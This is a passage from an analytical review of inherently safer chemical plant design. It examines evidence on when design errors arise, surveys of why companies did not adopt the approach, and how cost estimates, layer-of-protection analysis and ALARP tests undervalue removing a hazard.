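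They did the same for every defect, working back through the project schedule to the activity where someone first went wrong. Two engineers from the projects repeated the exercise and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Thirty-two defects began before the concept freeze, 25 between then and the design freeze, and one later. The largest group came from the analysis of requirements. For example, the customer's payload might turn out to be too heavy for the aircraft's intended range.

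Tan and colleagues then calculated how much of the programme's expected cost each period was responsible for. They counted every activity as one unit of work and added the rework it was likely to cause:

expected cost = number of activities × (1 + rework multiplier × probability of a defect)

For the period before the concept freeze, this is 17 × (1 + 13.0 × 0.59), or about 147 units. The last column below is each period's cost divided by its number of activities.

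| Period | Activities | Probability of a defect | Rework multiplier | Expected cost | Share of total | Cost per activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before concept freeze | 17 | 0.59 | 13.0 | 147.0 | 33.5% | 8.6 |
| Concept freeze to design freeze | 75 | 0.28 | 7.4 | 231.2 | 52.7% | 3.1 |
| Design freeze to production approval | 27 | 0.22 | 2.9 | 44.1 | 10.1% | 1.6 |
| After production approval | 16 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 16.0 | 3.7% | 1.0 |

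Tan and colleagues add the top two rows to get 86% and conclude that the data support the 80% rule. But the design freeze comes at the end of detailed design, long after the concept freeze, so the 86% includes most of the work that advocates of early choices would call late. The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because 92 of the 135 activities take place before the design freeze and would have accounted for 68% of the cost even if nobody had made a mistake.

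The last column is better evidence that early choices matter. Activities before the concept freeze make up only 13% of the total but account for 33.5% of the expected cost, and each one has nearly three times the expected cost of an activity in detailed design. The difference comes from both a higher rate of mistakes and more rework per mistake.

It is harder to say how much more rework early mistakes cause. In the abstract of the conference paper, Tan and colleagues write that early design changes cost 5 times more than later ones, but in the text they give a figure of 13, and they don't explain how they got the 5. The 13 mainly compares the average rework after a concept-stage mistake with the rework needed if the company had noticed the mistake at once and redone only the activity that caused it. The figure was 2.9 for mistakes found before the design freeze, 15.1 for those found in testing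 and 12.0 for those found in service. The rework multipliers in the table allow a more direct comparison between early and late decisions, and the 13.0 for concept-stage mistakes is less than twice the 7.4 for later ones.

The evidence is also limited because it comes from one company and the confidence intervals are wide. The journal article traces only one defect to the period after the design freeze, but its table lists six activities with defects in that period, so the third row is doubtful. Counting activities is also a crude way to measure cost, since a week of analysis and a flight test campaign can each count as one.

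The findings on detection are probably more reliable, because they need only a count of defects. The company found eight defects before the concept freeze, all of which must have begun in that period, so at least 24 of the 32 early mistakes got through the review that settled the concept. Across both programmes, 24 defects were discovered only in service. The company never corrected nine of the 58 because of the cost, and accepted that the aircraft would not meet the affected requirements. These late discoveries fit the objection that designers know least when they are freest to choose. An early review is worth less if the team can't yet recognise its mistakes, so Tan and colleagues recommend early prototypes and computer models.

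They also list earlier estimates of how the cost of a correction grows with time, which vary widely. In one passage they credit the software engineer Barry Boehm with a factor of 10 for bugs that users find in operation, and in another with a factor of 50. For NASA they give 50 in one place and a range of 29 to 1,000 in another. At the office-equipment maker Ricoh, correcting a defect cost $35 during design and $690,000 in field service, a factor of nearly 20,000. The cost rises in all these estimates, but no single multiplier could apply to a chemical plant. Manufacturers spend part of that money repairing many copies of a product that customers already own, whereas a chemical company may have built only one plant.

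The main limitation for safety is that only a failure to meet a requirement counts as a defect. An aircraft that met all 211 requirements would have had no defects, however hazardous its fuel or batteries. Tan and colleagues measured the cost of changing decisions that turned out to be wrong by the company's own standards. A plant with a large inventory of a toxic intermediate may meet every requirement its owners set, in which case this kind of record would not mention the inventory.

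### Accident records from chemical plants

The closest evidence from the process industries comes from accident reports. Kidam and Hurme (2012), in *Design as a contributor to chemical process accidents*, studied 284 cases from the Failure Knowledge Database. They counted a design error whenever a report recommended changing the plant's design or operating procedures. By that definition, 79% of the accidents involved at least one design error, and there were 526 errors in all. Kidam and Hurme then assigned each error to the stage at which designers would normally have made the final decision.

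| Stage | Errors | Share | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 26 | 5% | Overlooking reactions with contaminants |
| Preliminary engineering | 116 | 22% | Unsuitable process conditions, unwanted side reactions |
| Basic engineering | 170 | 32% | Wrong construction materials, poor arrangement of equipment |
| Detailed engineering | 166 | 32% | Dead-end pipes, no protection against static electricity |
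| Construction and start-up | 26 | 5% | Stressed or badly welded joints |
| Operation | 22 | 4% | Modifications that ignored the chemistry |

Research and preliminary engineering, roughly the concept stage, account for 27% of the errors, while basic and detailed engineering account for 64%. These figures give little support to the claim that early decisions fix most of the safety, if that means most accidents start with a mistake at the concept stage.

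Kidam and Hurme still recommend more attention to the early stages. They argue that mistakes about the basic chemistry are more serious and lead to further mistakes later, when engineers use wrong data to choose materials, cooling systems and relief valves. That is plausible, but they did not measure how severe the errors were. They do show that errors in preliminary engineering are concentrated in a few fundamental decisions, averaging 23 per category of error, compared with about 17 in each of the next two stages. Those averages depend on how finely they divided the categories.

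Assigning errors to design stages is partly a matter of judgement, because Kidam and Hurme inferred the stage from the type of error, without the project files. For example, they generally treated a wrong operating condition in a reactor as a research error, and one in a storage tank as a preliminary engineering error. An earlier researcher, Haastrup, had placed far more errors in detailed design and none in research. Kidam and Hurme suggest that he may have classified a runaway reaction as a badly specified reactor where they would blame a failure to study the chemistry. In their second paper that year, *Origin of equipment design and operation errors* (Kidam and Hurme, 2012), they also counted operating errors. Process design then accounted for 47% of the errors, detailed engineering for 26% and operation for 20%.

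Their eleven categories also leave out much of inherently safer design. They include layout, sizing, construction materials and protection, but none covers choosing a hazardous chemical route or keeping too much material on site. The most common error under protection is the lack of a nitrogen blanket, a layer of inert gas that keeps air out of a tank. Storing a flammable liquid without nitrogen therefore counts as a design error, but storing ten times as much of it as the company needs has no obvious category. The definition of an error also tends to exclude such choices, since investigators are unlikely to recommend a different chemical route for a plant that already exists.

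### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have directly measured how the potential to reduce hazards declines as a process plant project proceeds. The evidence from coffee makers and drones concerns cost in other industries, and the accident reports count mistakes. None of these sources compares the hazard of the design a company chose with that of the designs it could have chosen.

Writers on safety have often filled the gap with arguments about cost. Main (2002), in *Design Reviews*, reproduces a model in which safety measures become more expensive, more difficult and less effective once a company has made its tooling or begun production. He gives no data for it and notes that people concerned with quality had already made the same point about design changes in general. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, likewise argues that early design offers more opportunities at a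 lower cost, but insists that the approach applies throughout a plant's life. As late as 2016, Kidam, Sahak and colleagues wrote in *Inherently safer design review and their timing during chemical process development* that existing guidelines were too general and lacked both criteria for the reviews and the best times to hold them. They tried to derive both from past accidents.

The usual project file lacks the information needed to measure directly how much early decisions fix. At each stage, someone would have to record the alternatives that were still feasible, estimate the hazard of each in the same way, and work out the cost of switching. Researchers could then apply Ulrich and Pearson's method to hazards instead of dollars, comparing the range of hazard among concepts with the range among ways of completing and running one concept.

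Lawrence's estimates for methyl methacrylate allow a rough comparison between the choice of route and a later decision about storage. Choosing the best of his six routes instead of the worst cuts the possible deaths by about 66%. By his formula for explosions, cutting a stock from two weeks' supply to two days' would reduce the possible deaths from that stock by about 73%, so the storage decision could matter about as much as the choice of route. The comparison covers one product and relies on a simple index, and the 73% applies only to explosions. It also assumes that the plant could run on two days' supply, which would depend partly on how reliable its deliveries were.

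## Surveys of why companies did not adopt inherently safer design

Researchers have surveyed engineers and companies about inherently safer design several times since 1992. In the 1990s most design staff knew little about it, and few companies had a procedure for it. By 2002 everyone who answered a larger survey had heard of it, and most said they had used it. However, this survey covered a different group, and nobody checked what they meant by "used". The reasons for not using it changed less. Projects were short of time and money, new designs might fail, and the usual methods seemed safe enough.

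### Interviews in the 1990s

In March 1992 AEA Technology, a British consultancy, began a pilot study for HSE of how companies dealt with safety during design and whether they used inherently safer approaches. It searched the literature and interviewed a selection of chemical and nuclear companies. Mansfield and Cassidy, who reported the results, don't say how many companies took part and give no percentages, so the study is mainly useful for its description of how design teams worked.

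Inherent safety came up in only a few of the companies' safety studies. Many studies began at detailed design, when it was too late to change the process, and those done earlier in a project tended to focus on controlling hazards instead of avoiding them. Safety specialists knew Kletz's ideas, but most senior managers, chemists and designers did not, although they had the best opportunity to use them. Some specialists had tried to bring the approach into design work but had run into problems. Mansfield and Cassidy thought that companies had probably adopted the inherently safer processes already in use for other reasons, such as lower costs or a poor safety record.

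The European INSIDE Project followed in August 1994 with a larger review. Its researchers interviewed more than 20 companies, chosen to represent the industry from oil and bulk chemicals to pharmaceuticals. The sample included small and large manufacturers, engineering contractors and a firm that licenses processes. Mansfield, Turney and colleagues reported the results in 1995 in *How to Integrate Inherent SHE in Process Development and Plant Design* (SHE stands for safety, health and environment).

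Most of the companies had written procedures for development and design, but only about a quarter of these mentioned inherent safety or any of its principles. A few included an instruction to consider alternatives, usually without guidance on how to choose between them. Only about a fifth of the companies had development or design staff with a significant awareness of the principles. 40% of the companies gave chemists and engineers no specific instruction in safety, health and the environment, 43% gave some, and 17% gave instruction that covered inherent safety.

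Few companies formally involved a safety specialist in process development, and only about a third had done so by the design stage. For many, the HAZOP of the detailed design was the first structured safety review.

Most companies were nevertheless content with how they handled these matters. Many interviewees thought inherently safer approaches were worthwhile and would give them a competitive advantage, though several doubted that the approaches were cost-effective and wanted to see good case studies first. Interviewees could easily agree with the idea in an interview, but a company content with its methods had little reason to act on it.

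These interviews are the best evidence that few companies used inherently safer design systematically, because the interviewers asked about procedures, training and staff as well as opinions. But they cover only about 20 European companies and are more than 30 years old.

### Gupta and Edwards's survey

In 2002 Gupta and Edwards published a survey of safety practitioners in industry, universities and regulatory bodies. According to Edwards, they received 63 replies from 11 countries: 36 from industry, 24 from academics and three from regulators. All respondents had heard of inherently safer design. About 70% said they had used it, to varying degrees, and Edwards called that figure surprising.

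Gupta and Edwards also asked why people who knew about the approach did not use it. Edwards sorts the answers into three groups:

- Twenty-five answers (64%) came from people who were unconvinced of the benefits, including the cost, or who preferred traditional methods. Edwards labels this group "conservatism".
- Seven (18%) were that the company was safe enough already or that no regulation required the approach.
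- Seven (18%) were that suitable methods did not exist.

If 70% of the 63 respondents had used the approach, only about 19 had not, so these 39 answers can't have come from 39 people who had never used it. Either some people gave several reasons or some users explained why they did not use it more often. The 64% is therefore a share of answers and doesn't measure what share of companies were conservative.

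The "conservatism" group also combines several reasons. Edwards later says that the single reason respondents cited most often was the lack of a regulatory requirement. That reason belongs to a group with only seven answers, so none of the reasons behind the 25 answers in the "conservatism" group can have been cited more than seven times, and there must be at least four of them. The group puts an engineer who has calculated that an inherently safer design would cost too much together with one who prefers to copy the last plant.

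### Did the industry become more conservative?

Edwards compares the 64% with an earlier figure of 50% and infers that conservatism had increased. To get the earlier figure, he removes lack of awareness from a list of hurdles to inherently safer design, because everyone in the 2002 survey was aware of inherently safer design. He then rescales the percentages for the remaining hurdles so that they add up to 100%.

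He credits the earlier numbers to an article Kletz published in 1996. But they match the INSIDE interviews exactly, and Edwards uses the same names for the two hurdles he adds together. Here are the INSIDE figures with his adjustment:

| Main hurdle in the INSIDE interviews | Original share | Share without awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | 30% | Removed |
| Conservatism in design and management | 20% | 20/70 = 29% |
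| Cost and time pressures on projects | 15% | 15/70 = 21% |
| Need to meet legislative requirements | 15% | 15/70 = 21% |
| Others | 20% | 20/70 = 29% |

Conservatism and cost pressure together account for (20 + 15)/70, or 50%. The match is too close to be a coincidence, so Kletz was probably repeating the INSIDE results, published the year before.

Edwards also credits Kletz with an estimate that 70% of people were aware of inherently safer design, and treats the 100% in 2002 as an improvement. The 70% seems to come from subtracting the 30% for lack of awareness from 100%. But that 30% measures how often interviewees named lack of awareness as a main hurdle, not how many people were unaware. The INSIDE interviewers estimated that awareness was much lower, at about a fifth of companies' development or design departments.

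The rise from 50% to 64% is uncertain, partly because Edwards's adjustment of the earlier figure assumes that the companies that blamed lack of awareness would otherwise have named the remaining hurdles in the same proportions as the other companies. If they had all named conservatism or cost instead, the earlier figure would have been 65%, and there would have been no increase. If none of them had, it would have been 35%.

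The categories also differ, since the earlier 50% includes time pressure on projects and Edwards's later group does not. Some INSIDE companies complained that prescriptive rules hindered them, whereas respondents in 2002 said almost the opposite, that no rule required them to act. The INSIDE researchers interviewed companies, while more than a third of Gupta and Edwards's respondents were academics.

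The numbers are also too small to compare reliably. If about 20 companies each named one hurdle, the earlier 50% would represent about 7 answers out of 14. Even if both groups had been random samples of the same industry, chance could easily explain the difference between 7 out of 14 and 25 out of 39. Engineers gave conservatism and cost as reasons in both surveys, but the results can't show whether either became more common.

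### Later surveys

Later researchers studied the obstacles more than the number of companies that had overcome them. Jafari, Nourai and colleagues (2017), in *Barriers to adopting inherently safer design philosophy in Iran*, interviewed 47 process designers and process safety engineers from the country's oil, gas, petrochemical and chemical industries. Of the 21 barriers they identified, eight concerned the organisation, four concerned laws and regulations, and three each concerned the approach itself, technology and universities. These counts don't measure how serious each kind of barrier was.

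For the master's thesis *Inherently Safer Design Protocol for Process Hazard Analysis* (Dalhousie University, Canada), Rayner Brown (2020) asked industrial organisations how they used inherently safer design. The thesis lists seven replies, from two chemical companies, two oil and gas companies, a consultancy, a manufacturer and an agricultural business. Two had a protocol for explicitly considering inherently safer design, four did not, and the agricultural business did not comment.

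One of the two with a protocol was a chemical company that trained its engineers in "Safety in Design". Its procedure for changing a facility included comparing the alternatives by how inherently safe they were. The company said this had led it to stop using fired heaters to boil the liquid in distillation towers, and to install fewer flanges. The other chemical company had no protocol but said it often used the approach, depending on the project engineer.

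Seven replies are too few to estimate how common such protocols are, and none of these surveys is recent enough to describe the industry today. The answers also depend on what a survey asks. The two chemical companies would both say that they use inherently safer design, but at one of them the practice could disappear when an engineer changes jobs.

### Reasons in the respondents' own terms

One respondent to Gupta and Edwards's survey wrote that proposing a new design would mean convincing management and then making the changes with a reluctant staff. The respondent could lose the job if the results fell short ("my neck will be on the block," in the words Edwards quotes), while management would take the credit for a success.

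That view is reasonable, and people can hold it without disliking new ideas. Nobody will notice the main benefit of a new plant that works, which is that an unlikely accident has become impossible or less harmful. But if the plant falls short of its planned output, everyone will know who proposed it.

Time pressure came up in every decade. Grossel's managers told him it was "too late" to change a hazardous process. In the INSIDE interviews, companies said they were under growing pressure to get products to market before their competitors. Mansfield and colleagues explain that this pressure shortened development and made teams do more work in parallel, which left less time to consider alternatives. An oil and gas respondent told Rayner Brown that a "schedule crunch" works against any departure from traditional design.

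The same respondent wrote that project managers don't favour an inherently safer design because it is not usually the cheapest option. Edwards believes such designs normally cost less over a plant's life and that conventional cost estimates don't show the saving, but he admits that plant data have not confirmed this. The other oil and gas respondent complained that project staff leave or move on and will not be the ones who live with the plant. A saving in maintenance would do little to help a project team meet its construction budget.

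Drug companies have a further reason to keep the process they started with. They need pilot quantities quickly for clinical trials, so they make them in standard batch equipment. Regulators then approve the production process along with the molecule, and the company scales up that process to use as much of the remaining patent term as possible. The company therefore makes a lasting choice of process when speed matters most. This is an example of lock-in, in which past investment, approvals or habits make it too hard to switch to a better alternative.

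Even after an accident, a company may not have time to reconsider its design. Edwards describes a contract manufacturer that had to replace its supply facility after a fire and a major chlorine release. It could have installed equipment to generate chlorine on site, which would have been inherently safer, but it rebuilt its large storage tank and evaporator because that was the quickest way to restart and keep its customers.

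Some companies thought they were safe enough, and they had evidence for it. According to Edwards, the British chemical industry had a much lower rate of fatal accidents than construction, and no major accident had killed anyone outside a site since the mid-1950s. Such a record is weak evidence about very rare disasters, but with it, engineers would find it hard to argue for spending more. Companies may also have worried that praising one inherently safer plant would draw attention to their other plants and lead to demands for expensive changes.

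Edwards's account mixes survey answers with remarks from people in the industry and his own reasoning, and he is a committed advocate of the approach. For example, he partly blames a perceived move towards batch production, which tends to need larger inventories than continuous production. But a year earlier, in *Chemical Engineering*, he had written that he could find no evidence of such a move (Edwards, 2003). The respondents' own statements are more reliable evidence of how they saw the decision, although there are only a few of them.

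### Why HAZOP and QRA spread faster

Conservatism can't be the whole explanation, because the same industry adopted other new safety methods fairly quickly. In a 1996 review, Kletz noted that inherently safer design had spread much more slowly than quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which had reached the chemical industry only a few years before it. Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), which date from the same period, had also become routine.

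Mansfield and Cassidy suggest that HAZOP and QRA succeeded because each is an activity as well as a concept. A company can plan it, estimate its cost and assign people to it. For a HAZOP, a manager can book a team for a set number of days, give it drawings and expect a report at the end. Looking for a less hazardous process has no obvious end, and a team could spend weeks on it and find nothing.

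If this is right, inherently safer design needed its own procedure. Researchers soon supplied several, including Edwards and Lawrence's index and the INSIDE toolkit, but publishing them was evidently not enough to make companies use them. Three-quarters of the respondents in 2002 were unfamiliar with such indices. Edwards says that most of the available tools had not been tried, were too complicated for the early stages of a project, or did not cover economics. Respondents gave 39 reasons for not using inherently safer design, and only 7 of these concerned a lack of methods.

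Some companies did make inherently safer design a scheduled activity. Rayner Brown describes a review procedure that Exxon Chemical published in 1996. A team first lists the reactions, materials, quantities and operating conditions. It then goes through the process step by step, looking for ways to remove or reduce each hazard. The company also ran a one-day workshop to train people who would take part.

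Granherne, a firm that designs oil and gas installations, holds a workshop on inherently safer design before its first structured study of a project's hazards. Edwards, Foster and colleagues (2015), who worked there, explain in *Inherent Safety* that the lead engineers from each discipline attend. They discuss the design using keywords such as "eliminate", "simplify" and "separate", record their findings in a spreadsheet and assign people to follow them up. Like a HAZOP, the workshop has a date, a list of participants and a written result.

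This supports Mansfield and Cassidy's explanation, but Granherne also relied on a persistent advocate. Edwards had given lunchtime talks and safety briefings about the approach, and he and his colleagues consider committed project leadership crucial. Similarly, the INSIDE researchers had noticed in 1995 that companies that introduced only one or two measures, such as awareness sessions without management support, found that these had little effect or quickly lost momentum.

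HAZOP findings are also easier to act on, and having a procedure for inherently safer design would not change that. A HAZOP team can usually deal with a problem by adding an alarm or a valve, whereas switching to a better chemical route may mean throwing away work the company has already paid for. QRA is attractive because it produces a number, though that number may barely reflect the benefit of removing a hazard.

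### The case of the rotating packed bed

The slow progress of Higee, a rotating packed bed invented by ICI, shows how these reasons combine. Higee can do the work of a distillation column. In an ordinary column, gravity pulls the liquid down past the rising vapour. Higee spins the packing, which makes the liquid flow much faster and allows the equipment to be far smaller. According to Edwards, it can reduce the inventory by a factor of 1,000.

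In the early 1990s, Kletz used Higee, a type of rotating distillation equipment, as an example to explain why inherently safer design had not progressed faster. Higee worked satisfactorily, but very few units were in use, even at ICI, and most of those treated gases or stripped impurities from liquids instead of distilling. Operating managers doubted that rotating equipment would be reliable, although Higee runs at the speed of a centrifuge, a well-proven machine.

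Although Higee could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment, the economics were unattractive for a single project. If distillation accounts for 10% of a plant's cost, Higee would save 5% of the total, but it could delay the whole plant if it didn't work properly. Kletz thought project engineers were understandably reluctant to take that risk.

A large company that spends heavily on distillation every year, however, could buy one or two units to gain experience and cover any unexpected costs centrally instead of charging them to a single project. Kletz was surprised that the major companies had not done this. He blamed their reorganisation into separate businesses, which left some without a central department that could recommend or pay for such a trial.

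He predicted that Higee would "surely succeed" in the end. More than a decade later, Edwards reported that very few units were in use and most were in China. A few companies were testing spinning disc reactors, another compact design, but these remained largely in research laboratories.

Companies sometimes passed over inherently safer equipment even when the technology was familiar. Packed distillation columns are conventional equipment, and they are inherently safer than columns with trays because they hold less liquid. They are also usually smaller and cheaper. Edwards complains that companies often chose trays for new columns anyway. After the plant was built, they frequently replaced the trays with packing because they wanted more output.

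### What counts as use

Surveys can overstate the use of inherently safer design, because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. Edwards identifies 15 of the 63 respondents in 2002 as known enthusiasts. Even if all 15 said they had used the approach, about 29 of the other 48 (60%) must have said so too, so the enthusiasts alone don't explain the high figure. But Edwards does not report how many people did not reply to the survey, and they may have been less interested than those who did.

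"Use" is also a vague word. Engineers could truthfully say they used inherently safer design whether they had replaced a flammable solvent once or compared several chemical routes at the start of every project. The 70% figure from 2002 is therefore compatible with the finding that only a quarter of company procedures mentioned the idea in 1995, because many people may have used it occasionally in companies that had no system for it.

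Respondents don't always mean the same thing by "inherently safer design". Rayner Brown's survey asked how it had succeeded in each respondent's facility. The manufacturer listed tank covers and better chemical storage, but also ventilation, alarms and leak detection, and the last two are added-on protection. The consultancy that had a protocol said some of its evaluations were "very superficial". A researcher who counted only the yes and no answers would have missed both problems.

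Surveys and published examples may also understate good practice. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard handbook, engineers in many fields had applied these ideas for years without recognising what they had in common. In bulk chemicals, for example, companies adopted continuous reactors because they gave better yields and cost less to run, and often reduced their inventories as a result. An engineer who worked on such a reactor might truthfully say that the company had no policy on inherently safer design.

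The literature is a poor guide to how often companies adopt inherently safer design. When Kletz had a database searched for "inherently safer design", it returned few references, mainly his own papers. A search for papers on both "intensification" and "safety" returned four, three of which were about image intensification. Companies also keep cost information confidential, and Edwards knew of no published case with figures showing that an inherently safer design had saved money or time.

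The US Environmental Protection Agency once defended its decision not to require companies to search for inherently safer alternatives by arguing that many already adopted them without reporting it. In a statement quoted in AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities*, the agency said that hazard review teams regularly suggest such alternatives, including smaller inventories and different materials, and that companies make these changes as opportunities arise. The quoted passage gives no count of the changes. The agency later proposed a requirement.

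The agency was describing changes that did not involve completely new process technologies. Kletz and Amyotte likewise see the most progress in reducing stored materials. Many companies could be making such changes without reporting them, even if few compare chemical routes at the concept stage.

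## Why cost estimates and risk assessments give little credit for removing a hazard

Many engineers in the surveys were not convinced that inherently safer design would pay, and the calculations companies use to approve projects did little to persuade them. Conventional cost estimates include the usual safety equipment for every plant, so a plant that needs less of it may look no cheaper. In a risk assessment, once alarms and valves have brought the calculated risk down to the target, removing the hazard seems to achieve almost nothing.

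### How a cost estimate hides the saving

According to Edwards, estimators at the start of a project put the plant's capacity, type and main operating conditions into formulas fitted to the costs of existing plants. Later they estimate the price of each main piece of equipment and multiply it by a factor that covers everything around it, such as pipes, instruments and supports. After managers approve the plant and suppliers quote for the main equipment, estimators still use factors for the rest.

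The factors used to estimate a plant's total cost from the cost of its main equipment come from conventional plants, with the normal number of alarms, trips and relief systems. Suppose two designs each need £10 million of main equipment and the company's factor is 4. Both estimates come to £40 million. But if protective equipment makes up 20% of a conventional plant's cost (£8 million) and the second design needs only half of it, that design should cost £36 million.

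The error also affects the estimate of running costs, because estimators usually assume that maintenance and insurance are fixed fractions of capital cost. At a combined 5% a year, both plants seem to cost £2 million a year to maintain and insure. The second should cost £1.8 million at most, and probably less, since it has fewer instruments to maintain and smaller hazards to insure. The estimate therefore understates the second plant's profit and overstates its capital cost, and both errors make its return on investment look too low.

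Sometimes the method makes the safer design look more expensive than it is. Edwards and colleagues point out that a vessel strong enough to withstand the highest possible pressure costs more but doesn't need heavy relief valves. If the stronger vessel costs an extra £100,000, multiplying by a factor of 4 adds £400,000 to the estimate, and part of that is for relief equipment the design doesn't have.

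The bias should be weaker when a design makes the main equipment smaller, because the estimate for everything else is a multiple of that equipment's cost and falls with it. Edwards says that conventional methods make it "impossible" to demonstrate the better economics of inherently safer plants. That is too strong, because a large enough saving would show up in almost any estimate, and he himself cites a specialist company's claim that an entire plant built around a small continuous reactor cost less than half as much as the stirred tank alone in a conventional plant.

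Edwards reports that safety, health and environmental equipment makes up 10 to 50% of the capital cost of a conventional plant. For a £40 million plant, that is £4 million to £20 million, and no design could avoid all of it. The percentages come from industry insiders, not published accounts. His description of how estimators work is more convincing, since a company can check where its own factors come from.

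Correcting an estimate takes extra work early in a project, and Edwards doubts that estimators will spend unbudgeted time on a calculation that might lead them to recommend a new kind of plant that doesn't work. He also says that companies wanted to recover any capital they spent within a year, and few maintenance savings would repay an investment that quickly. Drawing on their work at the oil company BP Amoco, Dalzell and Willing say in *Safer Design* that managers press for savings on each system and component separately. Managers may therefore reject stronger equipment even when it would more than pay for itself by reducing the need for safety systems elsewhere.

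### How protection layers use up the credit

Many companies calculate risk with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified form of QRA. According to *Key Issues after 30 Years of implementing LOPA* (2026), several companies developed it internally before publishing their methods in 1997. The analyst multiplies the frequency of an initiating event, such as a cooling failure, by each protection layer's chance of failing. This is the same calculation as for the tank with a cut-off switch, but with more layers. If the result is above the company's target, the team adds a layer or improves one.

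Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A runaway reaction could release a toxic gas and kill 100 people. The cooling fails once in ten years. An automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, a system that captures the gas also fails one time in a hundred, and operators miss the alarm one time in ten. The accident happens only if all three layers fail:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 accidents a year

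That is one accident in a million years, which meets the company's target. A chemist now proposes a route that doesn't involve the gas. If the plant will run for 30 years and the company values each life at £2 million, the safety benefit of the new route is:

0.000001 × 100 × £2 million × 30 = £6,000

This would hardly pay for a study of the new route. The £2 million is realistic, since HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives a similar official example. In it, an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 240 is expected once in 100,000 years, and eliminating it at a plant with 25 years left to run is worth £8,200.

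The new route is worth so little because the analyst has already counted the risk reduction from the protective layers. Without those layers, the plant would cause an expected 10 deaths a year, and removing the hazard would be worth £600 million over the plant's life. Whichever measure the analyst counts first gets nearly all the credit, and companies that add protection before they consider alternatives always count the layers first.

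The company's own financial interest is even smaller. HSE estimates that employers bear only £111,200 of the cost of a workplace death, which would reduce the £6,000 to about £330. A disaster would also destroy the plant, but its low frequency makes that loss look small too. The 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people and caused an insured loss of $3.6 billion in 2013 prices. At one chance in a million a year, such a loss would average about $108,000 over 30 years.

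*Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* criticizes some companies for asking how reliable a safety system must be to meet the risk target, but not whether there is a better way to lower the risk. In extreme cases, where designers find they need the highest grade of reliability, the international standard IEC 61511 requires them to consider making the process inherently safer or adding more layers of protection, according to Edwards and colleagues. A company can therefore comply without changing the process.

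### When the layers fail together

£6,000 is a fair value if the accident really would happen only once in a million years, and the company could then save more lives by spending its money elsewhere. But the multiplication behind that estimate assumes that the layers fail independently, and a company that cuts its maintenance budget may neglect the shutdown system, the gas capture system and the alarm at the same time. If all three are out of action together for 1% of the time, or three to four days a year, the cooling will fail during one of those periods about once in a thousand years (0.1 × 0.01).

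| Illustrative example | Layers fail independently | All layers out of action 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accident frequency | One in a million years | One in a thousand years |
| Expected deaths in 30 years | 0.003 | 3 |
| Value of removing the hazard | £6,000 | £6 million |
| Chance of 30 years without an accident | 99.997% | 97% |

Protective layers can also fail together for reasons other than neglect. Ashford and Zwetsloot (1999), in *Encouraging Inherently Safer Production in European Firms*, note that a company may expand a plant until its output exceeds what the protective equipment can handle, sometimes because managers trust that equipment too much. The accident itself can also disable the equipment.

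Ordinary uncertainty about accident frequency matters less here than shared failure, which makes a thousandfold difference. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous installations, warns that estimates of accident frequency may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A tenfold underestimate would raise the value of the new route to £60,000, which is still very little for a change of chemistry.

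Analysts can allow for shared failure if they know about it, but they would have to predict how well a company will maintain its equipment decades from now. *Are your credits worthy*, by Lay, Long and colleagues at the US Department of Labor, warns companies to make sure that the safeguards they take credit for are robust enough to manage the hazard. If a plant doesn't contain the toxic gas, its safety from that gas doesn't depend on maintenance, but the standard calculation gives no credit for this.

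### ALARP after the money is spent

To apply the British ALARP test, HSE's inspectors divide the cost of a safety measure by its benefit. If the risk is already very low, a company can reject the measure only when this ratio is more than 1, and perhaps more than 2. If the risk is on the edge of being unacceptable, the ratio must be at least 10. At a ratio of 10, the company in the example might have to spend up to £60,000 to remove the hazard.

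The timing of the test matters a great deal. Suppose the three layers cost £1 million to install and £50,000 a year to maintain, or £2.5 million over 30 years without discounting. Choosing the new route at the concept stage would add £2 million to the cost of the plant but make the layers unnecessary, saving £500,000 even before counting any safety benefit.

Once the company has built the plant, switching to the new route might cost £20 million. The £1 million for the layers has already been spent, and the switch would save at most £1.5 million in maintenance. The company would pay a net £18.5 million for a safety benefit of £6,000, a ratio of about 3,000 to 1. No inspector could call that reasonably practicable, so the existing layers pass the test. If the true frequency were one in a thousand years, the ratio would be about 3 to 1 and the company might have to rebuild.

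Edwards makes this criticism of the safety reports that British companies write for major-hazard sites. The reports cover operating plants, where companies can show that a redesign would cost far too much. HSE accepts that a measure required on a new plant may not be reasonably practicable on an old one. The company is right to ignore money it has already spent, since rebuilding for a benefit of £6,000 would be wasteful, but nobody made the comparison earlier, when the new route was cheap.

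The test can also come too late for a plant that is still being designed. Stephens and Round (2017), in *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design*, explain that engineering firms usually carry it out near the end of a design project because it relies on a risk analysis that needs design details. On several projects, safety staff had to search unrelated documents for the reasons behind earlier decisions. When a decision looked wrong, it was often too late to consider an alternative without missing the schedule. Dalzell and Willing found the same problem offshore, where specialists assessed the risk after the team had settled most of the design. Investment then went mainly into controlling accidents and limiting their effects, because engineers could quantify those benefits.

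Protection layers can even remove the duty to consider further measures. HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, set the factor at zero for risks in the "broadly acceptable" range if the plant followed good practice. Companies then only had to consider measures that were obvious and cheap, so a company that added enough layers to reach this range could ignore even the £6,000.

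British policy limits how companies can use these calculations. HSE says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be the only argument in an ALARP decision and can't undermine established good practice. Its inspectors also take a precautionary approach when serious harm is plausible and the evidence is too uncertain to rule out a measure on cost. These rules give an inspector grounds to question the £6,000, but they don't reduce the cost of a redesign. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, though it did not intend to change the principles it uses to judge which risks are tolerable.

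### No signal from accidents that don't happen

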